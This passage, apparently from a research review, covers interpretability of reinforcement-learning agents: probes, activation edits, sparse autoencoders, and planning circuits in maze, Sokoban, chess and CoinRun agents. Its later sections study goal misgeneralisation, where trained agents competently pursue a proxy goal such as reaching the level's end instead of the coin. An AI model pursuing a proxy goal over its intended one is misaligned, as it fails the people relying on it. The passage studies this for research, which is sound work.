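The researchers also reset individual layers to the weights they had before training. For nearly all agents, resetting the memory layer did little harm, which on its own might suggest that memory was unimportant. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a memory layer with random weights still passes information forward, and the layers around it can learn to use that information.

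Reliance on memory makes an agent harder to explain. Occlusion maps are made by altering the current frame while leaving the agent's memory unchanged, so they can't show how earlier frames influence it. This hardly matters for a Fetch agent trained without randomised visuals, but an agent trained with them may move partly because of what it saw in previous frames, and even a clear map of the current frame would leave that out.

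### What "entangled" means here

Dai and colleagues report that randomised agents have more entangled representations, meaning that the network's activations overlap more between test conditions. In interpretability research, an entangled representation usually means one that mixes together things a person would like to see apart, such as the position of the target and the position of the arm.

The measure is the soft nearest neighbour loss, which *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss* (2019) used to study how image classifiers arrange their classes. The robot study uses test conditions as the classes. Let $x_n$ be the activations for one frame, reduced to two dimensions, and $y_n$ the condition the frame comes from. For a batch of $B$ frames,

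$$L = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B} \log \frac{\sum_{a \neq n,\; y_a = y_n} e^{-\lVert x_n - x_a\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{b \neq n} e^{-\lVert x_n - x_b\rVert^2/T}}.$$

Each exponential is a weight that is large for nearby frames and almost zero for distant ones. The temperature $T$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The fraction is the share of a frame's total weight that belongs to frames from the same condition, so the loss is higher when the conditions overlap more. If two conditions form separate clusters, the share is nearly 1 and the loss is nearly 0. If the share is 80%, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. If the two conditions are thoroughly mixed, the share is about a half and the loss is about 0.69.

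The randomised agents scored higher than their plain counterparts in all sixteen comparisons, which covered four layers and both arms, with and without joint input. Scores tended to rise from the early layers to the later ones. The natural interpretation is invariance, meaning that the network has discarded the difference between a frame with a yellow ball and one without, so both produce much the same activity.

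A network could have just two activations, one for the target's horizontal position and one for its vertical position, neither affected by lighting or distractors. Activations for frames from every condition would then overlap completely, giving the highest possible entanglement, even though the task variables are neatly separated and each activation has an obvious meaning. A network that produced the same activations for every image would also have the maximum overlap, but it would be useless. Entanglement between conditions therefore measures how far a network ignores the differences between them, and it must be interpreted alongside the network's success rate. It is not evidence for or against the idea that a person could understand what the network does represent.

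The exact scores are less reliable than their ordering, because reducing activations to two dimensions distorts distances and the study lists the temperature as 0, which the formula does not allow.

### Appearance and the diversity hypothesis

The hypothesis predicts that varied appearance makes features that describe appearance easier to interpret. The sharper edge detectors and lower spectral entropy in the first layer are consistent with this. In CoinRun, by contrast, retraining on random characters and objects did not make the generated images readable. But even without randomised visuals, the Jaco agents had more structured second-layer filters than the Fetch agents, apparently because their task was harder.

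No human raters scored these agents' features, and the agents were trained either with randomisation or without it, with no intermediate levels. A closer equivalent of the CoinRun experiment would draw textures from a fixed set, increase the size of that set from ten to many thousands, and give blind raters a forced-choice test at each size. Randomising the robot's appearance and the background separately would show whether the features that become clearer are those for the part of the scene that varied. The memory layer would need its own test, because the convolutional filters could become easier to interpret even as more of the agent's decisions came to depend on earlier frames, which the filters are no longer processing.

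## Finding goals, plans and concepts with probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

In the studies of CoinRun and the robot arms, researchers started from a network's filters and activations and tried to work out what they responded to. Researchers can also start by naming something an agent might keep track of, such as the square it is heading for or the moves it will make next, and then look for it in the hidden layers. This approach has produced some of the most detailed accounts of game-playing agents. But these studies didn't compare the insides of agents trained on different amounts of variety, so they provide only indirect evidence about the diversity hypothesis.

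### Linear probes and their controls

Let $z$ be the activations of one layer. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property computes

$$g(z) = \sigma(w^{\top}z + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a quantity such as a score, the probe leaves out $\sigma$. The researcher collects activations from many situations in which the property is known, fits $w$ and $b$ on some of them, and measures accuracy on the rest. The agent's own weights don't change.

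AlphaZero is a program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) fitted probes for more than a hundred chess concepts to every layer of the network at many stages of training. Each layer has 16,384 activations, enough for an unconstrained probe to learn complicated rules of its own, so they added a penalty that drives most of the weights in $w$ to zero.

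A high probe score can still be misleading, because some properties are so easy to compute from the raw input that a probe would find them in almost any network. McGrath and colleagues therefore also trained probes directly on the input. As another control, they trained probes to predict random numbers assigned to the positions, which a probe can only do by memorising.

Another control is to probe an untrained network. Suppose an agent has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, which are 1 when a key and a lock are in view and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can distinguish having exactly one of them in view from having both or neither, so a linear probe on the raw input fails. A layer with random weights might happen to pass on $a$ and $b$ and also compute $\max(0, a + b - 1)$. Then $a + b - 2\max(0, a + b - 1)$ is 1 when exactly one object is in view and 0 otherwise, so a linear probe on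 this layer is perfect even though the network has learned nothing. McGrath and colleagues followed AlphaZero from its random starting weights, so any rise in a probe's accuracy during training can be attributed to learning.

### Changing the activations

Even with these controls, a probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information the probe detects, and McGrath and colleagues accept that their probes can't distinguish a concept from something that accompanies it. Often the input can't be changed in a way that separates the two. For example, if a queen stands between its king and an attacking piece, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check, so two concepts change at once.

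Changing the activations avoids this problem. The edits to the CoinRun agent removed a feature and showed that the agent needed it. A researcher can also write in a new value, such as "the box will go left", and check whether the agent acts accordingly. This test is more specific because the label implies what the agent should do next.

The simplest edit adds the probe's direction $p$ to the activations $h$. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, make the smallest change that raises the probe's score $p \cdot h$ to a chosen level $\alpha$:

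$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p\rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - p \cdot h).$$

If $p = (1, 2)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, the score is 4. To raise it to 14, the formula adds (2, 4), which gives (4, 5) and a score of 4 + 10 = 14. Adding $p$ itself would give (3, 3) and a score of 9, a change that might be too weak to affect the agent.

An edit that is too strong may push activations outside the range the network normally produces, and the agent may then act erratically for reasons unrelated to the label. Researchers can check for this by adding a random vector of the same size, or mostly avoid the problem by copying activations from another real situation.

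### Cheese in a maze

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trained agents to find cheese in Procgen mazes. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these agents, a network with 15 convolutional layers. It had trained on 100,000 mazes in which the cheese was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares. A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map. The researchers moved the cheese, looked at the maps and found 11 channels whose activations moved with it.

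To test the label, they replaced the activations of these 11 channels with ones from a different maze. If the channels hold only the cheese's position, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. They measured how often the replacement changed the agent's most probable action at the square where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner separate. The action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the activations came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

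The 11% means that the channels also carry something other than the cheese's position, and a second measurement suggests that this may be a large share of what they carry. Over all the open squares of 30 mazes, activations from a random maze changed the action probabilities by an average of 1.26%. Activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88%, so most of the effect remained. For 11 channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%.

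Mini and colleagues then tried to redirect the agent by setting just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, at a chosen position in a cheese channel, to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured this for each target square with the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of taking each step on the direct path there from the start. In 13 by 13 mazes without cheese, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11 cheese channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of detecting cheese.

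With a probability of 0.695 at every step, a direct walk of ten steps has only about a 3% chance of being completed. The average also hides differences between squares. Redirection worked best near the route to the top-right corner and was less reliable further away, although it still raised the probability of reaching distant squares.

Another edit used the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference usually made the agent behave as if there were no cheese. Adding it instead had no effect, so the direction doesn't control how strongly the agent pursues cheese. Subtracting it also worked in other mazes, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze.

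Knowing that the agent tracks the cheese isn't enough to predict whether it will go there. In mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

The network is one of a set of 15 that could test the diversity hypothesis well, because one property of their training varied by a controlled amount. That property was the size of the top-right region where the cheese was placed, which ranged from a single square to 15 by 15 squares. Mini and colleagues examined the internals of only the 5 by 5 network and compared the others by behaviour. The two networks with the smallest regions never went after cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. If the hypothesis is right, these two should have few or no cheese-tracking channels, and the channels should become clearer as the region grows. Repeating the replacement test on all 15 networks would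 check this without any new training.

### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 by 8 area. The agent can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Two research groups studied a network called DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three recurrent convolutional layers and runs through them three times before every move, with each run called a tick. The layers keep the shape of the board, so every square has its own activations, and these carry over from one move to the next. The network has no built-in world model, but it solves more levels if it gets extra ticks before its first move, as one would expect of an agent that plans.

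Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". A probe that used only the activations at that square did far better than one trained on the raw board. Adding activations from the eight neighbouring squares hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores each part of the plan at the square it concerns.

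When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues found that several routes grew at once from tick to tick, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked. When they made the agent stand still for the first five steps of a level, the predictions became more accurate over the 15 extra ticks. During training, the agent began to benefit from extra time at about the point when its plans became decodable.

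To test whether the agent follows these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" direction to squares on the short route, and added the direction for the long route's first step to the square where that route began. The agent then walked the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited, and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. With random directions of similar size, the agent walked the long way in about 30% of cases and pushed the box the long way in 4% to 32%. Results varied widely between random directions, so a disturbance on the short route sometimes seems to be enough to make the agent avoid it.

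The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 hand-made designs. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their own DRC network in 2024 and tested similar probes on hard levels from a standard collection. The table shows how well four probes predicted the future and how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended. Prediction is measured by the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses. The best-case column counts an edit as successful if at least one alternative direction worked without obviously ruining the level.

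| Probe | Prediction (F1, %) | Average effect of edit (%) | Best-case effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Which target is filled next | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box predicts nearly as well as the one for box directions, but editing the agent's activations along it almost never changes what the agent does. A reader who saw only the first column would conclude that the agent has several plans. The agent does act on what the box-direction probe finds, and that probe predicts at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance.

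The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, apparently to gain time for planning, although every step reduces its reward. At the start of such circles, its box plan had an F1 score of 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments elsewhere, and the plan then improved faster than usual. Making the agent wait for six steps at the start of an episode removed about three quarters of the early circles.

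### The planning algorithm in the weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read the network's plan without a probe. They inspected all 96 channels of its hidden state and identified 59 that mark the future path of a box or the agent. For example, a high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means a box will move right from there. They could not label 21 of the channels.

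Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the number of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't account for the difference. Editing the agent-movement channels changed the agent's action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the earlier probe. For box movement, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margins of error. The researchers suggest that probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

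The weights between these channels show how a plan forms:

1. Filters that detect boxes, targets and the agent activate a few squares next to them in the path channels.
2. Other filters extend each path by one square at a time in the same direction, or more weakly around a corner. Some work forwards from the boxes and others backwards from the targets.
3. Walls produce negative activations. These spread back along a path that has run into an obstacle and erase it, so another path can take over.
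4. Where paths in different directions compete for the same square, their channels suppress each other until the strongest wins.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested individual steps. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when they removed the weights that let "down" and "right" suppress each other. When they made the negative activations at obstacles positive, the network failed to erase the path in 85% of cases for channels that hold long-term plans and 49% for short-term ones. The 2024 study had found no sign that the network compares competing plans, and the fourth step fills part of that gap. The account still doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch between boxes.

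All of these agents trained on a large set of randomly generated levels, 900,000 of them in the two studies by Taufeeque and colleagues. Neither group varied the number of levels. Similar channels and weights appeared in four more networks trained from different random seeds, so they were not a fluke of one training run, but this doesn't show whether they depend on the diversity of the training levels.

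The suppression between directions appeared after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. An episode takes tens of steps, so the agent had probably played a few hundred thousand episodes by then and cannot have needed all 900,000 levels. Training the same network on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels would show how many it needs. Taufeeque and colleagues checked the extra seeds with a program that labels a channel by how well it predicts future moves. The same program could count path channels in each new network without human raters.

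### Boards larger than those in training

Bush and colleagues show their agent planning in levels with extra boxes, with walls that appear and disappear, and even with no agent on the board, but they give only examples, not success rates. Taufeeque and colleagues measure success rates on larger boards. Their network's output layers only accept boards of the training size, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these layers with probes that read the next move from the last recurrent layer. On levels made for human players, the altered network solved 221 of 486 that were no larger than the training size (45%), 38 of 203 that were larger in one dimension (19%), and 64 of 484 that were larger in both (13%). Size accounts for part of the failure on larger levels, but many of the levels were too hard for the network regardless of size.

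The network solved a simple zig-zag level up to 15 by 15 squares and failed every larger version. The 2025 study explains why. As a path grows beyond 10 to 15 squares, its activations fade, because the weights that extend it are only as strong as a small board requires. Multiplying these weights by 1.2 enabled the network to solve zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and another level at 40 by 40, which it had previously solved only at 20 by 20. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix describes a 40 by 40 level where 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.)

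In this case, studying the network's internals explained why it failed to generalise and led to a partial repair. The stronger weights helped on a few hand-made level designs, but there is no success rate for them on a broad set of large levels.

### Chess and the "only if" half

Chess seems a natural test of whether readable features require varied training (the "only if" half of the hypothesis), because AlphaZero always played the same game from the same starting position.

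McGrath and colleagues took many of their concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers wrote explicit formulas for things such as king safety and threats. They added 116 of their own, including forks and pins, and tested the probes on positions from human games. For numerical concepts they used

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m (c_m - g_m)^2}{\sum_m (c_m - \bar{c})^2},$$

where $c_m$ is the concept's true value in position $m$, $g_m$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar{c}$ is the average value. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0.

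The $r^2$ of probes for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was very low early in training, but after 64,000 steps it exceeded 0.75 from the tenth of the 20 layers onwards. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate were more accurate in deeper layers. Many concepts became easier to decode from around 32,000 steps, and a second training run followed much the same course. Other concepts, particularly ones about pawns, were never decodable. The number of pieces on each side was decodable everywhere, including in the raw input, so decoding it is not evidence of learning.

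These results don't count against the "only if" half unless chess lacks diversity. Chess has only one level, but the agent never sees a level as a whole, only positions, and AlphaZero's training drew about 4 billion of these (4,096 in each of a million steps, with repeats). The designers deliberately varied the games by choosing the first 30 half-moves partly at random and adding noise to the move probabilities. The opponent also changed, because it was always a recent version of the agent. If diversity means the range of situations an agent encounters, as in *Generalization through Diversity*, AlphaZero's training was so diverse that an agent could not have succeeded by memorising it.

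On this view, AlphaZero is compatible with the hypothesis, because its concepts mostly describe arrangements of pieces, which varied across its training games. A fairer test would train two chess networks that differ only in the variety of their games, then run the same probes on both. For example, one network's games could start from a short fixed list of openings, with the noise removed.

The rules of chess never varied, though, and under the hypothesis, readable features at a given level of abstraction require diversity at that level. Whether a checkmate threat belongs to the arrangement of pieces or to the rules is debatable. The Sokoban weights are a clearer case. They encode what a move does, for example, that a push to the right takes a box one square to the right and that walls block it. These rules were the same in all 900,000 levels, yet Taufeeque and colleagues could read them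 from the weights. This is a counterexample to the hypothesis taken literally, since it would require the rules to vary.

A defender of the hypothesis could argue that the network's design made the rule easy to read, because its layers have the shape of the board and its filters can only reach neighbouring squares. But CoinRun's network was also convolutional, and Hilton and colleagues took its hard-to-interpret later layers as support for the hypothesis. Chess and Sokoban both fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which a fixed rule can produce readable structure if the agent has to apply it in enough different situations.

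The AlphaZero probes also provide weaker evidence than the CoinRun ratings, because they show only that chosen concepts can be decoded from its activations. McGrath and colleagues didn't edit the activations to test whether AlphaZero's moves depended on those concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders on game agents

A probe can only find concepts that researchers have already thought of. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, so the researchers searched for new chess concepts without using human labels. They checked that another AI agent could learn each concept, then studied whether four leading grandmasters could understand and apply the concepts.

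Sparse autoencoders are now a common way to search without labels. A layer may represent more things than it has activations, with each thing spread over several of them. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions and tries to rebuild every activation vector from a few. In the standard form given in *SAEPO* (2026), with ReLU as the activation function, it computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b,$$

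and training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert f\rVert_1.$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector, $f$ lists how active each feature is, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the features' directions. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active.

Suppose $b$ is zero and the directions include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, which gives a penalty of $7\lambda$. It is also 5 times the third direction, which gives a penalty of only $5\lambda$, so training favours the single feature. The directions must have a fixed length, as they do in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which applies autoencoders to models of chess and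 Othello. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. As *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains, both terms stay small when each feature follows one quantity that is present only occasionally. The objective does not require that quantity to be something a person can name.

A common variant replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps the $k$ strongest features and sets the rest to zero. DuPlessie's *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* applies this variant to an agent that plays the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The agent's last hidden layer has 512 activations, and the autoencoder has 2,048 features, of which up to 50 can be active at once.

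About 80% of the features never came on in 1,000 test games. That left roughly 410 to fill the 50 places in each frame, so a working feature was on in about 12% of frames on average. DuPlessie considers features that are on in more than 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable, but many of the working ones were rarer than that. One of the two features he presents as representative was on in 1.05% of frames, when the player was moving left along the bottom of the screen. It made the agent more likely to continue left or turn up, and less likely to turn back. The agent trained only on this game, with some random and repeated actions for variety, and DuPlessie didn't test how varying its training would affect the features. A few interpretable features in such an agent are weak evidence against the "only if" half.

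Sparse autoencoders didn't improve on single channels in a Sokoban agent. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) trained them on the 32 channel activations at each square and picked out the readable features by eye. These features marked targets, solved and unsolved boxes, and the agent's next move, all of which single channels already represented. The autoencoder feature for targets had almost the same F1 score as the best channel (98.0% and 97.8%), but the features for the agent's next move scored 5.9 points lower on average than the channels. The listed features don't include the long-range box paths that turned out to be central to the agent's planning.

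Sparse autoencoders can only help if features are spread over several channels. Most features in the Sokoban network had their own channel, and those in the CoinRun network corresponded closely to single channels. Sparse autoencoders may help more in larger networks that represent many more things.

Researchers can also train an autoencoder to find features that matter for behaviour. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a term to the autoencoder's objective favouring features that predict the agent's action scores, then compares the features with concepts such as which shape the agent selects. A feature can predict an action without causing it, so researchers still need to test the features by intervening on them. Training an autoencoder with or without this term leaves the agent unchanged, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained their Procgen agents together with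 a clustering module.

If a researcher uses sparse autoencoders to compare an agent trained on 100 levels with one trained on 100,000, a difference in the number of interpretable features could come from the autoencoders' settings instead of the agents. For a fair comparison, the two autoencoders would need to reconstruct the activations about equally well with the same number of features active, and the researcher would have to report unused features separately.

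## Readable features that fail to predict behaviour in new situations

Hilton and colleagues found a feature in their CoinRun agent that responded to coins and raised the value estimate. This result suggested that the agent would head for coins. In 2021, other researchers moved the coin away from the end of the level, and the same agent ran past it to the right-hand wall.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

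Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent trained in situations where two goals coincided competently pursues the wrong one in a new situation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, distinguishes the intended objective, which is the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, which is the reward the agent appears to maximise. In CoinRun, the intended objective is reaching the coin, while the behavioural objective seems to be reaching the end of the level. Both earn the same reward on ordinary levels.

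An agent can also fail because it no longer acts sensibly, rather than because it competently pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, illustrates the difference with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the guide skilfully, collected repeated penalties and earned less than it would have by standing still. Only the failure with the bad guide is goal misgeneralisation.

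Langosco and colleagues turn this distinction into a formula. They compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a policy takes through a new environment:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The agent explanation gives the probability of the path for something pursuing each possible goal $R$. The device explanation gives it for each fixed rule $d$ that links observations to actions without any goal. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each goal or rule. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward and its path is more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation.

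They tried this on a 20-by-20 grid, with paths they constructed to imitate each kind of failure. The formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading reliably to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in CoinRun they judged the agent's goal by watching it play.

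Both definitions concern behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that theirs doesn't require the network to contain a representation of a goal, so a researcher may find no such representation even in a case that clearly meets the definition.

Examining an agent's network is still worthwhile because it might reveal which goal the agent has learned when its behaviour doesn't. Two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training, a situation that *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its behaviour alone, assuming that a world model guides the agent.

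### The coin feature on levels with a moved coin

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of the Procgen version of CoinRun. They then put the coin at random places the agents could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over chasms, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The agent that Hilton and colleagues had published did the same, collecting the coin only when it ran into it by chance.

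The group then used Hilton and colleagues' interface to examine the published agent on the moved-coin levels. The coin generally no longer received any positive attribution. When they extracted a new set of features from these levels, none stood out as a coin detector. Several had coins among their strongest examples, but those examples also included buzzsaws or coloured ground. In one episode, the agent's value estimate rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than when the coin did.

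Jacob Hilton replied that the agent was clearly best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he questioned the group's conclusions about its internals. He first pointed out that the published agent had trained on the original CoinRun, whereas the moved-coin levels came from the Procgen version, which has no speed display. The agent therefore faced two changes at once, and the missing display matters because the coin feature also responded to the speed display. This objection weakens every conclusion drawn from running the published agent on those levels. It doesn't apply to the group's own agents, which trained and played on the Procgen version.

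Hilton also pointed out that the group had used the moved-coin levels twice, once to choose the features and once to measure their attribution. The original coin feature could still have been present and had some influence, but too little for the factorisation to pick it out again. Measuring the attribution of the feature found on ordinary levels when the agent plays the moved-coin levels would test this.

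Even then, a low attribution could have two causes, because attribution is an activation multiplied by an average gradient. Suppose that on ordinary levels the coin feature has an activation of 2 and an average gradient of 0.1, so its attribution is 0.2. On moved-coin levels, the attribution might fall to 0.04 because the activation drops to 0.4, which would mean the lower layers no longer detect the coin. It might also fall to 0.04 because the average gradient drops to 0.02, in which case the network still detects the coin but the upper layers give it little weight. Hilton expected a mixture of both.

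The new features' labels were also doubtful because they were based only on the strongest examples. These objections do not cast doubt on the observed behaviour or on the coin label's failure to predict it. It is still unknown whether the agent failed to recognise the moved coin or recognised it and kept running.

The published paper adds two measurements that avoid the problem of the two versions because they were made on the group's own agents. Langosco and colleagues compared the value estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. This result may be compatible with the original coin feature, because that feature's effect on the value could be small, as it was when the feature responded to a background shape.

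They also built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The value estimate peaked just before the wall, where the coin would normally be. An agent that sought high-value states would have stopped there, but this one ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it. The value function had apparently learned to rate reaching the wall highly, while the policy had learned to move right. An accurate explanation of the value function would therefore have predicted the wrong behaviour.

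Hilton and colleagues didn't include the coin feature in their editing experiments. They could have tested its role without moving the coin, by removing the feature and running the agent on ordinary levels. If the agent had still finished levels as before, that would have shown that it didn't need to detect the coin to reach it.

### Which property has to vary

Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Agents trained with just 2% of these levels ran past the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. If the training set had the usual 100,000 levels, 2% is about 2,000.

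A tiny incentive was enough to change what the agents learned. If an agent that ignored coins did as well as the baseline agent in the paper *CoinRun*, it would miss the coin in 44.5% of the levels where the coin's position is random. Those are only 2% of all levels, so it would lose about 0.9% of its total reward.

Training on 100,000 layouts did not prevent the failure and may have been necessary for it. Langosco and colleagues list two conditions for goal misgeneralisation: training must be diverse enough to produce robust skills, and another goal must be correlated with the intended one during training. An agent that has memorised 100 levels gets lost in a new one, whereas an agent trained on 100,000 layouts can navigate a new level well but run to the end instead of to the coin. To separate the two goals, training must vary the coin's position relative to the end of the level.

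In other environments, other properties need to vary during training. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection. Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step training episodes, so collecting shields made sense. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, didn't make this mistake.

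In a maze game built by Langosco and colleagues, the agent collected keys and earned a reward for each chest it opened with a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was nearly always worthwhile. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

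Randomising the goal's position doesn't remove every ambiguity about what the goal is. In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line at a random position. When the agent later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered, and adding more mazes with yellow lines would not have changed that.

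A designer who doesn't know which goals coincide can't choose the right property to vary, so one response is to search automatically for levels that distinguish the goals. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training objectives. Domain randomisation maximises the average reward over levels, while minimax regret minimises the worst-case expected regret, which is the gap between the reward an agent could have earned and the reward it did earn.

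Suppose that 1% of levels separate the two goals, and that an agent with the wrong goal earns 5 on these levels and 10 on all the others. Its average is 9.95, so training that only approximately maximises the average may leave it unchanged. But its regret on the separating levels is 5, so a method that prioritises high-regret levels will train it on them repeatedly. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist when training approximately maximises average reward, but not when it approximately minimises worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, domain randomisation led to misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods resisted it better, but didn't always find the policy that the theory describes. These methods also need a generator that can produce the separating levels, which the standard CoinRun generator can't.

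### Networks that predict CoinRun's reward

What the coin means to an agent is hard to isolate, because the agent also has to learn how to move. *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) studied a simpler case by training networks to predict the reward for a single step of CoinRun from images taken before and after it. The reward was 10 if the character reached the coin and 0 otherwise. The networks never played the game. They were trained by supervised learning on about 900,000 steps recorded from a trained agent, each labelled with its true reward.

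Only 0.93% of the steps earned a reward, so always guessing the average gives a mean squared error of $10^2 \times 0.0093 \times 0.9907$, or 0.92. A network trained for 15 passes through the data had a test error of 0.046, 95% lower, and one trained for 40 passes reached 0.038. Both had learned the reward well by the usual standard of error on held-out data.

Filan then edited 16 scenes in which the character reached the coin. In one version he moved both to the left together. In another he put the coin above the character, which jumped to meet it. He also showed the networks images of random noise. The table gives the average predicted reward.

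| Input | Correct reward | 15 passes | 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scene | 10 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Character and coin moved left | 10 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Coin above the character | 10 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Noise, same image twice | none | 9.9 | 70.5 |
| Noise, two different images | none | 7.3 | 40.1 |

Both networks assigned no value to a jump up to the coin, and both predicted high rewards for noise. The network with the lower test error did much worse on noise, so test error on ordinary play did not predict these failures. If an agent rewarded by such a network could find a screen full of static, it might prefer that to a coin.

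The networks had learned to recognise more than the end of the level. They seem to have needed the coin and the character together, in roughly the usual arrangement. Filan extended the platform past the coin, removed the coin, and replaced it with an enemy, but none of these edits appeared to fool the networks.

Filan fitted linear probes to test whether the networks represented the distance between the character and the coin. The best probe on the 15-pass network used its third convolutional layer and had a mean squared error of 11.4, against 17.2 for guessing the average distance. The same layer of an untrained network gave 16.9, so most of the improvement came from training. On steps where the coin was close enough to be plainly visible, the best error was 0.86, against 1.83 for guessing. In the fifth layer, from which the network computes its prediction, the probes did no better than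 guessing on either set of steps.

Filan concludes that the networks lack a good linear representation of distance, but concedes that they may not need one, because a network could store some other function of the distance and check whether it passes a threshold. The network's design supports this caution, since its five layers use filters 3 pixels wide and no pooling, so each activation in the last layer depends on a patch only 11 pixels wide. That may be enough to detect contact, which is all the reward requires, but no single activation can depend on both a character and a coin that are far apart.

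Filan's own check also makes the probe results look less damning. He trained other networks to predict the average distance between dots of the same colour in a picture. These networks had to use distance, yet the best probe still had about half the error of guessing (0.0236 against 0.0498), much as in CoinRun with the coin in view. The failure on the rearranged scenes is therefore stronger evidence than the probe results that the CoinRun networks didn't represent "the character has reached the coin".

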